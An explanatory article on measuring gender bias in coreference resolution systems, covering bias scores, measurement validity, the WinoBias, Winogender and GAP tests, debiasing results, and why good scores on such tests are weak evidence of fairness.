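# Gender Bias in Coreference Systems and the Measurement of Demographic Disparities

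## What coreference systems do and what a bias score is meant to show

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Software for translation, question answering and dialogue depends on it, because a program that cannot work out who "she" is will also get wrong who did what. Since 2018 researchers have tested coreference systems for gender bias, mostly by comparing how accurately they handle sentences about women and sentences about men, and they usually report the result as a single number, called a bias score. How well this score indicates discrimination against real people depends on the test sentences, formula, sample and labels used to produce it.

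In a classic riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon looks at the boy and exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which most people reportedly fail to see. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar error in the rule-based system in CoreNLP, a language toolkit from Stanford. In a sentence about a surgeon, the system linked a masculine or neutral pronoun to the surgeon, but not a feminine one. The system dates from 2011, so the error is old, but it is a clear example of what the tests look for.

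Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate coreference resolution with a news item about Victoria Chen, an executive at Megabucks Banking whose pay jumps as "the 38-year-old" becomes the company's president. The system first picks out the mentions, which are stretches of text that refer to something, such as "Victoria Chen", "her", "the company" and "she". It then compares each mention with those before it. A mention-ranking system scores every earlier mention as a possible match, adds a "none of these" option, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For "she", the probability of "Victoria Chen" should be high and that of "Megabucks Banking" low. The system picks the most probable option for each mention, then joins the links into chains, so that "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she" are grouped as one person.

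Gender is often a good cue in this process. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, Maryam has a theorem, and "she is exciting" refers to Maryam while "it is exciting" refers to the theorem. But the English word "surgeon" has no gender, so systems have used statistics for words like it. Many systems of the 2010s used a list of nouns with gender counts from 85 gigabytes of web news, in which, as Rudinger and colleagues note, 9.2% of the mentions of "doctor" were female. When nothing else in the text helps, that figure is some reason to think "she" is less likely to refer to a doctor, but it is irrelevant when the rest of the sentence settles the matter. Because the system must choose one answer, a tendency in the statistics can lead it never to link "she" to a doctor.

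### Scoring the links

Suppose human annotators have gone through some articles and marked, for 1,000 pairs of mentions, whether both refer to the same person. These human answers (gold labels, in the jargon) serve as the ground truth. A system then makes its own decision about each pair, with these invented results:

| | Annotators: same person | Annotators: different people |
| --- | --- | --- |
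| System links the pair | 60 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| System does not link the pair | 40 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here (60 + 880) / 1,000, or 94%. This makes the program look better than it is, since a program that never linked anything would still get 90%. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to the same textbook, gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier that must find 100 tweets about a pie company among a million labels every tweet "not about pie". It is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100 tweets.

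Precision is the share of the system's links that are correct, 60 / 80 or 75%. Recall is the share of the true links that the system found, 60 / 100 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), or about 67% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system gains little by linking every pair of mentions, which would give perfect recall but 10% precision and an F1 of only 18%. Coreference competitions average three F-measures, which count links, mentions and whole entities respectively.

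To get a bias score, a researcher fills in one such table for feminine pronouns and another for masculine ones, and compares them. If recall is 70% for "he" and 55% for "she", the gap is 15 points. Some researchers instead report a ratio, or the share of sentences in which the system's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) define a bias measure as a metric applied to a dataset. They observe that what a coreference test captures depends mostly on the dataset, because the metric is nearly always F1 or accuracy. WinoBias and Winogender, two sets of sentences about people in various occupations, mainly test for stereotypes. GAP, the gender-balanced collection of 8,908 ambiguous pronoun-name pairs in *Mind the GAP*, tests whether a system works as well for women as for men, which a good result on stereotypes doesn't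 show.

### Disparity, discrimination and harm

The 15-point gap is a disparity, a measured difference between groups in a system's outputs or errors, whatever its cause. Calling it discrimination is a stronger claim. Discrimination is direct when someone treats people worse because of their group, as when an employer throws out applications from women. It is indirect when a rule that applies equally to everyone disadvantages one group without good justification, such as a minimum height for a desk job, which excludes more women than men and has nothing to do with the work.

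No formula determines whether a difference between groups is justified. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that accurate decisions often require factors that correlate with legally protected traits. It is not obvious how strong the correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a factor must be to keep it despite the correlation. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) has a similar proviso in its standard that language models' performance should be "equal, or justifiably different, across groups".

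Coreference gaps fit these categories awkwardly. If a system links "he" to the surgeon but does not link "she" in an otherwise identical sentence, its output depends on gender itself, which looks like direct discrimination. But the surgeon in the test sentence is fictional, so nobody has been harmed yet. Whether a real woman ends up worse off depends on where the software is used and what people do with its output.

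She might suffer a harm of allocation or a harm of representation. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) say that harms of allocation arise when an automated system distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly between social groups. Harms of representation arise when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example of a representational harm. The newspaper *El País* quoted a female professor in a Spanish sentence that had no pronoun, as Spanish grammar allows. The English translation needed one, and the translation program supplied "he". English readers therefore took her for a man, though she did not lose a job as a result.

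Such errors could lead to harms of allocation. A hiring program that summarises reference letters might fail to connect "she" with "the engineer" and leave half of the engineer's achievements out of her file. For a long time, researchers mostly speculated about such harms without measuring them. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems from before May 2020, 20 of them on coreference. Thirty papers gave harms of allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. About one in six named both an immediate harm of representation and a more distant harm of allocation, typically an effect on résumé screening, and many of these papers never measured the distant effect.

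One reason bias tests don't measure real outcomes directly is that language systems do not usually hand out jobs or loans themselves, according to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023). *Characteristics of Harmful Text* acknowledges that performance tests are abstracted from real outcomes, but defends them as easier to create and as a likely sign of later harm. That link to later harm still has to be checked. Blodgett and colleagues argue instead that representational harms are bad in their own right and should be studied as such. This seems right, but it limits what a score can support. A stereotype score may be good evidence of how a system portrays women, but a claim about women's chances of getting a job needs separate evidence.

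### Validity and reliability

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought to this debate a vocabulary that social scientists had used for decades. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or, in this case, a program's gender bias. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and the inference always rests on assumptions. Using income to measure socioeconomic status, for instance, assumes that a wealthy artist with a low income has a low status. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from mismatches between a construct and its measurement, which people overlook when they treat the two as the same.

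Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same on repetition. Validity is the degree to which it reflects the construct and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Height makes the difference plain. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*-th reading is

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error in that reading. When the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on *h*. Jacobs and Wallach consider readings that vary by several inches from one day to the next because the person's shoes count towards the height, and such readings are unreliable. Suppose instead that the person wears the same boots every time, with a 5 cm heel. Each reading is now *h* + 5 + *εₙ*. The readings agree closely with one another and are all about 5 cm too high, so the measure is reliable and invalid. A thousand more readings would only pin down the wrong number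 more exactly.

The same thing can happen to a bias score. If the "she" sentences in a test are harder than the "he" sentences, the extra difficulty adds a roughly constant amount to the gap. Adding more such sentences makes the score steadier but no more accurate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the framework to language models that grade text, likewise treats systematic errors as a problem of validity and random errors as a problem of reliability.

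Running a coreference system again on the same sentences will often return the same answers, so a new set of equivalent sentences is a better test of a bias score's reliability. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, to whom a statistical model gave 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A bias score that changed that much between two equivalent sets of sentences would be about as hard to trust. But a change in score may reflect a real change in the construct, for instance because a developer has retrained the system.

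Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, with seven aspects. For a coreference test, they mean roughly that the scores should look plausible (face validity) and that the test should cover what belongs to the construct and nothing else (content validity). The scores should agree with those of already validated tests (convergent validity), though agreement means little if both tests share a flaw. They should not vary with something unrelated, such as sentence length (discriminant validity). A system with a bad score ought to make more mistakes about women in ordinary news articles too (predictive validity), and the scores should support hypotheses that matter to the field, perhaps that training text with few women in it makes bias worse (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the score. If a developer adjusts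 a system until a well-known test shows no gap and then advertises it as fair, the test has had a bad effect even if the score was calculated correctly.

Content validity is probably the most troublesome of these for gender bias, because people disagree about what the construct is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict. One researcher may hold that a fair system never changes its answer when "he" becomes "she", and another that it makes equally many mistakes about women and men. A system can meet the second standard and fail the first if its mistakes about "he" and "she" fall in different sentences. An argument over which formula is correct may therefore be an argument about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate those values openly.

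### What a score leaves out

A metric can also be incomplete because it covers too few situations or too few kinds of error. Results on English sentences about occupations show little about how a system handles medical notes, novels or other languages. A test that checks only whether a system picks the wrong person will miss cases where it picks nobody, which Rudinger and colleagues found to be common with "they".

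A test that uses only "he" and "she" also leaves out people who use other pronouns, so it cannot expose failures on those pronouns. Dev and colleagues point to Cao and Daumé's variant of GAP, which replaces gendered words with gender-neutral ones and can reveal such failures where the original cannot. Even when a test includes women, an average over all of them may hide a much larger gap for some, such as older women or Black women.

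Outside coreference, measurements can also mislead when they use recorded outcomes in place of the real ones. Some American health systems used models to pick patients for extra care, and many of those models used the cost of care as a proxy for patients' needs. People with poor access to care have lower costs, however ill they are. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black and that Black and white patients with comparable future costs were not in comparable health. An evaluation that compared predicted costs with recorded costs could have missed the problem.

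A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. Rudinger and colleagues write that their sentences can demonstrate gender bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, and Dev and colleagues want anyone who publishes a bias measure to state whether it could ever imply that a system is free of bias. Even a bad score demonstrates bias only if the sentences being compared differ in gender and in nothing else that affects the answer.

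Coreference comes closer to meeting that condition than most subjects do. In one Winogender sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she knew it was too late". "She" is the paramedic, and a researcher can change the pronoun to "he" without changing any other word or the correct answer. Rudinger and colleagues showed each of 720 such sentences to ten online workers, and 94.9% of the 7,200 answers matched the intended one. A bank's loan decisions are much harder to judge. The bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, groups may differ in how often they repay, and nobody can resubmit a woman's application with her sex changed and everything else in her life the same.

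## How WinoBias and Winogender test for occupational stereotypes

The paramedic sentence comes from Winogender, a test that Rudinger and colleagues published in 2018. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) independently released a similar test, WinoBias, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*. Both groups wrote short sentences about two people, at least one of whom is identified only by occupation, such as "the paramedic" or "the physician". They checked whether the pronoun's gender affected which person a coreference system linked it to.

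The "Wino" in both names comes from Winograd schemas, sentences that Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense in machines. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of research on that test, gives the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests. WinoBias and Winogender vary the pronoun instead, and the correct answer stays the same.

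### Two people and one pronoun

Rudinger and colleagues wrote 120 sentence templates, two for each of 60 occupations. The template about the paramedic who knew it was too late has a counterpart in which the CPR goes on "even though she was already dead", so "she" has to be the passenger. Each template takes "she", "he" or "they", and the second person is either given a role, such as "the passenger", or called "someone", which makes 120 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. The sentences are slightly clearer than the online workers' 94.9% agreement suggests, since a majority vote gave the intended answer for 718 of the 720. Both exceptions use "they", so an ambiguous sentence is unlikely to explain why a system gives different answers for "he" and "she".

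WinoBias is larger, with 3,160 sentences, but covers only 40 occupations. Both people in each sentence have an occupation, and the sentences come in two types. *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus* (Emami, Trichelair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a typical Type 1 sentence: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she", but working that out requires knowledge of the world. In the US labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, 38% of physicians were women, so the "he" version is pro-stereotypical and the "she" version is anti-stereotypical.

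In a Type 2sentence, such as "The accountant met the janitor and wished her well," grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to. If it referred to the accountant, it would have to be "herself". Janitors were 34% female, so "her" is anti-stereotypical. Zhao and colleagues expected these sentences to be easier for systems to resolve.

A system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, for both sentence types. Zhao and colleagues tested each gap for statistical significance, so a small difference that could be due to chance doesn't count as a failure. The rule sets no minimum accuracy.

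Gender stereotypes can mislead a system more strongly in WinoBias than in Winogender. In the WinoBias sentence about a physician and a secretary, "she" makes the physician, the right answer, seem less likely and the secretary more likely, because 95% of secretaries were women. The passenger in the Winogender sentence has no such stereotype. The same system may therefore show a larger effect on WinoBias without being any more biased.

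WinoBias also labels an occupation as stereotypically male or female even when that gender holds only a bare majority. Salespeople were 48% female, so a female salesperson counts as anti-stereotypical, while editors were 52% female, so editing counts as a women's occupation. Few readers would have strong expectations about the gender of either. Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, found that two later systems made most of their errors on occupations with a very uneven gender split. Including the evenly split occupations therefore probably reduces the average gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

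### The 2018 results

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems: a rule-based one from Stanford, a statistical one from Berkeley that weighs many hand-designed features, and a neural network from the University of Washington, then the best published system. These are their F1 scores on the half of WinoBias meant for development:

| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Gap | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti | Gap |
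| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |

The six gaps average 21.1 points, the paper's headline figure. (*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* mistakenly gives 21.1 as the largest gap, which is 39.2.) The neural system scored higher on Type 2 sentences, but its score still fell by 13.5 points when the pronoun went against the stereotype, even though the grammar allowed only one answer.

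Rudinger and colleagues tested the same Berkeley system, a version of the Stanford one and a different neural network. Changing "he" to "she" changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs for the rule-based Stanford system, 28% for the statistical Berkeley system and 13% for the neural network. On sentences that humans resolve the same way for either pronoun, each change means the system got at least one of the two versions wrong.

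The neural system linked "he" to the occupation 87% of the time and "she" 80% of the time, when the correct figure for both is 50%. Because it picked the occupation so often, its answers had little room to change with the pronoun, so its low 13% does not show that it did the task well. Its accuracy was around 50% at best and fell to 36.7% on feminine "gotcha" sentences. Rudinger and colleagues call a sentence a "gotcha" when the stereotype suggests the wrong person, as when a librarian helps a child choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading". All three systems did worse on gotchas, for both pronouns.

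The errors also followed gender statistics for the occupations. For each occupation, Rudinger and colleagues took the share of feminine pronouns that a system linked to it and subtracted the share of masculine ones. They then correlated this difference with the percentage of women in the occupation and with the percentage of female mentions in the list of noun counts from web news, which the systems used.

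| Correlation with | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women in employment | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Female mentions in text | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. For the rule-based system and the text counts, this is about 76%, so the system's preferences closely followed the counts. For the neural system, it is only 12%. All three systems followed the text counts, which were skewed towards men, more closely than they followed real employment.

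The results for "manager" show how the skew can grow from the workforce to web text to coreference systems. Women were 38.5% of American managers, but only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in the web text were female, and none of the three systems linked a feminine pronoun to the manager. This last result is weak evidence, because each system was tested on only four sentences that had a manager and a feminine pronoun, and the pronoun referred to the manager in only two of them. The pattern across 60 occupations is much stronger evidence, although later critics have asked whether even the full tests have enough examples.

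### Closing the gap

Zhao and colleagues looked for the causes in the sources the systems had learned from, including OntoNotes, the collection of annotated texts on which developers train and test coreference systems. Over 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and the masculine mentions are more than twice as likely as the feminine ones to include a job title, so OntoNotes gives systems few examples of women with jobs.

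To reduce the bias, the researchers trained the systems on both the original texts and gender-swapped copies. A program made the copies by replacing names with codes and then swapping gendered words, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father", so "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house". The researchers derived the swapping rules from phrases that online workers had rewritten for the other gender. "Her" needed extra care because it can correspond to "him" or "his". In the combined texts, every passage about a male lawyer has an otherwise identical passage about a female lawyer, so the pronoun's gender no longer helps a system guess the occupation, while other useful patterns remain.

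The other cause was the ready-made resources that the systems used. The neural system used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. In these embeddings, "man" tends to be closer to "programmer" than "woman" is. Zhao and colleagues substituted a version that other researchers had adjusted to weaken such associations. For the statistical system, they balanced the male and female counts in its list of nouns. They did not change the rule-based system because it cannot be retrained.

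The neural system's scores on Type 1 sentences changed as follows, with its F1 on ordinary OntoNotes text in the last column:

| Version | Pro | Anti | Gap | OntoNotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced by codes | 73.5 | 51.2 | 21.3 | 66.4 |
| Codes and debiased embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 66.5 |
| Codes and gender-swapped data | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
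| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 |

The gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1 because the anti-stereotypical score rose by 13.4 points and the pro-stereotypical score fell by 12.1. The average of the two scores rose only slightly, from 62.7 to 63.4. (The paper gives the gap in the second row as 21.3, though the two scores there differ by 22.3.)

A crude model helps to explain this. Suppose a system works out a share *k* of the sentences from their meaning, follows the stereotype in a share *s*, and picks one of the two people at random in the rest. Its accuracy is then

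*pro = k + s + (1 − k − s)/2*

*anti = k + (1 − k − s)/2*

The gap between accuracy on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences is *s*, the share of sentences in which the system follows the stereotype. The average of the two accuracies is (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the share it understands. If F1 is roughly the share of correct answers, the original system followed the stereotype in about 27% of the sentences and understood about 25%. After retraining, it followed the stereotype in 1% and understood 27%. By this estimate, retraining mostly replaced stereotyped guesses with random ones, and many of the original system's correct answers on pro-stereotypical sentences came from following a stereotype that happened to match the answer.

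This fits a complaint by Emami and colleagues that the systems of the time did not use context. They see gender bias as one part of that general problem. A system that understood who hires whom, and why, would not need the stereotype. Still, removing a stereotype helps even if comprehension stays poor, because the remaining errors no longer fall mainly on people in jobs unusual for their gender.

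The score on OntoNotes dropped by only 1.4 points, nearly all of it from replacing the names. On the half of WinoBias kept for final testing, the neural system's Type 1 gap fell from 27.2 to 2.1, though its average on Type 2 sentences also fell, from 82.9 to 78.2. Zhao and colleagues report that the statistical system also passed. It did on the final test, but on the development half its remaining Type 1 gap of 1.9 points was statistically significant.

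### The same systems on ordinary text

Zhao and colleagues found that gender affected performance on ordinary text much less than the 26.6-point gap suggests. OntoNotes contains too few documents about women for a direct comparison, so they ran their gender-swapping program on its development texts and compared the scores before and after. The neural system went from 66.4 to 65.9 F1, which they did not consider a significant drop, and the statistical one went from 61.3 to 60.3. Both systems had been trained with names replaced by codes and no other correction. The same neural system had a gap of over 20 points on Type 1 sentences.

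Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other clues. A news article usually supplies plenty, because it may mention the same person several times or mention nobody else whom the pronoun could fit. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left such clues out of WinoBias. This makes the choice hard enough that even a weak preference can decide the answer, so the preference is easy to detect. But for the same reason, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how often the preference causes errors elsewhere.

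The half-point drop is weak evidence of fairness, however. OntoNotes scores cover every kind of link, including those between companies, places and things, which a gender swap does not change. If, hypothetically, only one link in 40 joined a gendered pronoun to an occupation, a loss of 20 points on those links would lower the overall score by about half a point. Zhao and colleagues say that mistakes made by the swapping program make the result a lower bound on the bias, but these mistakes could understate or overstate it, since a missed swap leaves the text unchanged and a half-finished one makes it harder to read.

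A better comparison needs ordinary sentences that mention occupations. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for 14 grammatical patterns that link a pronoun to an occupation. They collected about 108,000 sentences in a dataset called BUG. On 1,720 sentences that people had checked, a newer neural system, SpanBERT, did 6.0 points better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, so the effect also exists outside constructed sentences. Extra training on anti-stereotypical sentences from BUG cut the gap to 2.9 points and lowered overall accuracy by one point.

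Lior and Stanovsky then ran SpanBERT on both kinds of sentence. Its gap was 13.1 points on sentences from WinoBias and Winogender and 2.2 on a sample of BUG balanced across occupations. But SpanBERT got only about 61% of the BUG sentences right, against 80% of the constructed ones, and Lior and Stanovsky suggest that its poor performance on real text left less room for a gap. Levy and colleagues had earlier found that as the distance between the pronoun and the occupation grew, SpanBERT's accuracy fell toward chance and the gap shrank. A small gap can therefore come from a system that is failing for other reasons, so this comparison alone does not confirm that constructed sentences exaggerate bias.

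Lior and Stanovsky also tested people and found the opposite pattern. Online workers saw each sentence for a fraction of their normal reading time and then answered a question about it, such as what gender the cashier was. At half the normal time, the workers' gap was 6.5 points on the natural sentences but 1.2 on the constructed ones, perhaps because they had got used to the repetitive templates. How a gap on constructed sentences relates to one on real text therefore depends on who or what is reading.

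### Why a pass proves little

Zhao and colleagues write that WinoBias can "certify a system has gender bias", but add in a footnote that it may not be able to certify that a system has none. Rudinger and colleagues make the same point about Winogender using terms from medical testing: it has high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value. If a system's answer changes when only the pronoun in a sentence changes, that one pair of sentences is enough to refute the claim that the system ignores gender when it should, whereas unchanged answers on a thousand pairs support the claim only for similar sentences.

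Some systems pass for reasons unrelated to fairness. *WikiCREM* (2019), which introduces a large training set for coreference, evaluates models that hide the pronoun before choosing a person. Swapping "he" for "she" cannot affect these models, so they show no bias on Winogender "by design", and the paper uses the test mainly to measure accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that the usual methods for debiasing embeddings hide gender bias without removing it. If so, a system with debiased embeddings could pass WinoBias and still show the bias in another task.

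A model can appear unbiased on one test and biased on another. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers to steer its training. One of them, ArmoRM-8B, scored the "she" version of a Winogender sentence above the "he" version about 51% of the time, which is nearly even. On StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text, the same model favored the stereotypical one in about two-thirds of the gender items, the worst result of the five models they examined closely. Their version of Winogender compares the scores of two sentences without checking whom the pronoun refers to, so an even score does not show that the model would pass the original test.

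Winograd schemas themselves had a similar history. Computers eventually did very well on them, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that this was weak evidence of common sense. The paper describes a tension between making a test easy to score and making its results conclusive.

### From diagnosis to ranking

Researchers soon began to use the two tests to compare systems, which requires reading good scores as well as bad ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a much larger set of Winograd-style sentences and used Winogender to compare models trained on different data. It defines one gap for each gender:

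*ΔF = accuracy on feminine non-gotchas − accuracy on feminine gotchas*

and ΔM in the same way for masculine pronouns. For the neural system that Rudinger and colleagues tested in 2018, ΔF is 50.8 − 36.7 = 14.1 points and ΔM is 49.2 − 46.7 = 2.5. The paper describes zero on both, along with high accuracy, as the ideal.

The condition about accuracy is essential, as results from a public leaderboard soon showed. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) added Winogender to a widely used set of language tasks, as a diagnostic outside the overall score. It used a version by Poliak and colleagues (2018) that turns each sentence into a yes-or-no question about whether a statement follows from it. The leaderboard's "gender parity score" is the percentage of he/she pairs that get the same answer. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 97.8, close to the human score of 99.3.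 But its accuracy was 51.7%, barely better than chance, against 99.7% for people. A program that always gives the same answer gets 100 for parity and 50% for accuracy, so it would rank above both BERT and humans on parity alone. Wang and colleagues warned that a model can score high on parity with poor accuracy, and that a good score does not mean a model is unbiased.

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) reports that larger language models had higher accuracy and higher parity on Winogender than smaller ones of the same family, but were more sensitive to gender in a fill-in-the-blank test. Anyone who compared the models on Winogender alone would have concluded that increasing model size reduces gender bias.

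Some researchers also changed what the sentences measure. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) compares methods for debiasing language models on a version of WinoBias in which the model fills in a blank where the pronoun was. The paper treats a smaller gap between the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words as greater fairness. This measures which pronoun the model predicts, whereas the 2018 test measured whether a system correctly identified whom a given pronoun referred to. One of the rival methods reduced the gap on a Llama model almost to zero, but largely by making the model fill the blank with other words, which the paper tracks separately and counts against the method.

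*The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses WinoBias to test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. It calls GPT-J-6B and Falcon3-7B the "fairest" models because their calibration errors were low and similar for masculine and feminine pronouns. This similarity did not hold for GPT-J-6B on Winogender, where it again had the lowest overall error but a substantially higher error for feminine pronouns than for masculine ones.

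Good scores have become even weaker evidence that a model is unbiased as the tests have aged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that Winogender has been used in so much research that large language models may have memorised its sentences during training. A model that has seen the sentence about the paramedic and the passenger many times can answer correctly for both pronouns and still follow the stereotype in a new sentence. Small changes in wording can also change the scores, as researchers found when they rewrote the sentences and when they built WinoPron, a corrected successor to Winogender.

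## Why sentences about women and men can differ in difficulty

Unlike Winogender's sentences, real text doesn't come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. An encyclopedia has some passages about women and others about men. If a system does worse on the passages about women, it may be handling gender badly, or those passages may be harder.

GAP, short for "gendered ambiguous pronouns", is the best-known test built from real text. Kellie Webster and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Mind the GAP* in 2018. Each passage comes from English Wikipedia and contains a pronoun and two candidate names of the same gender, so the pronoun's gender doesn't help a system choose between them. One passage reads "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison." Here "her" refers to Kathleen, and the other candidate is Theresa. A system has to find the names itself, so it can also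 wrongly answer Myra.

### Equal numbers of women and men

To build GAP, Webster and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages containing two names and a pronoun, with the pronoun first, in the middle or last. Fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and the search returned nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. The researchers therefore sampled passages with feminine pronouns more heavily to make the numbers equal. They also took at most three passages per gender from any page, and balanced the data so that the pronoun referred to the first name as often as the second.

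Three people labelled each passage. All three agreed on 73% of them, and Webster and colleagues dropped the 2% that had no majority label. In many feminine passages the pronoun matched both names, because a woman appeared under a stage name and a married name, or because one name was a soap-opera character and the other was the actress who played her. Removing these left fewer feminine passages than masculine ones, so the researchers discarded enough masculine passages to restore equal numbers. That left 4,454 passages, with 2,000 for development, 2,000 for testing and the rest for tuning.

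GAP's bias score is the F1 on feminine passages divided by the F1 on masculine ones, so a score below 1 means the system does worse on the feminine ones. The table gives the results for four systems on the development passages. The last column gives the same ratio for pronouns and names in OntoNotes, the collection all four systems were trained on.

| System | GAP, masculine F1 | GAP, feminine F1 | GAP ratio | OntoNotes ratio |
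| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, 2013 (rule-based) | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning, 2015 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2016 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2017 (neural) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The systems rank in opposite orders on the two collections. The 2017 neural system looks the fairest on GAP and by far the least fair on OntoNotes, while the rule-based system looks the least fair on GAP and does better on women than on men in OntoNotes. Some of this may be chance, since the feminine pronouns in the OntoNotes comparison refer to only 104 different people or characters. But the reversal is a reason not to treat the ratio as a fixed property of a system.

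Zhang and colleagues write that GAP's size and gender balance provide "a more equitable foundation for evaluating pronoun resolution" than earlier tests. The balance stops masculine passages from dominating the overall score, but it doesn't make the feminine passages as easy as the masculine ones.

### Programs that ignore gender

Webster and colleagues found the first evidence of this problem when they scored a program that picks a name from the passage at random. The program can't be biased because it doesn't use gender, yet its ratio was 0.90, which would place it in the middle of the table above. The researchers suspected that feminine passages contained more names, and therefore more wrong answers to choose from.

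To check, they limited the choice to the two candidate names. The random program's ratio then rose to 1.06, close to even. A more sensible rule matches subject pronouns to subject names and object pronouns to object names. Its ratio rose from 0.94 to exactly 1.00, which means it worked equally well for women and men.

In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) marked every personal name in the 2,000 test passages by hand. Masculine passages had 5.55 names on average and feminine ones 6.30. They also ranked the names in each passage by distance from the pronoun, with 1 as the closest. The correct name had an average rank of 1.86 in masculine passages and 2.32 in feminine ones.

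Kocijan and colleagues also replaced GAP's F1 score, which penalises a system more for answering Theresa, the listed wrong candidate, than for answering Myra, although both answers are equally wrong. They used accuracy instead, the share of passages in which the system picks the right name, and left out the roughly 10% of passages in which neither candidate is right. Their bias score is feminine accuracy divided by masculine accuracy.

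On this score, a random guesser gets 0.849. The size of the effect follows roughly from the name counts. A program choosing at random among *n* names is right with probability 1/*n*, so the averages suggest

*(1 / 6.30) / (1 / 5.55) = 0.159 / 0.180 ≈ 0.88*

This only approximates the measured ratio, because the guesser's accuracy is the average of 1/*n* across passages, which differs from 1 divided by the average *n*. For example, if one passage has 2 names and another has 10, the average of 6 suggests an accuracy of 17%, but the guesser is right half the time on the first and a tenth of the time on the second, or 30% overall. Most correct guesses come from passages with few names, and more of those passages are about men. The name averages may also include passages that the accuracy score leaves out.

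A program that always picks the nearest name does even worse on women, with a ratio of 0.776. Its overall accuracy is 41.2%, with roughly 46% on masculine passages and 36% on feminine ones. In the prison sentence it answers Myra. A program that always picks the third-nearest name correctly answers Kathleen, and its ratio is 1.347. Its overall accuracy is only 15.6%, but it does better on feminine passages because the right name is more often further away in them. Taken at face value, its ratio would wrongly suggest a strong bias against men.

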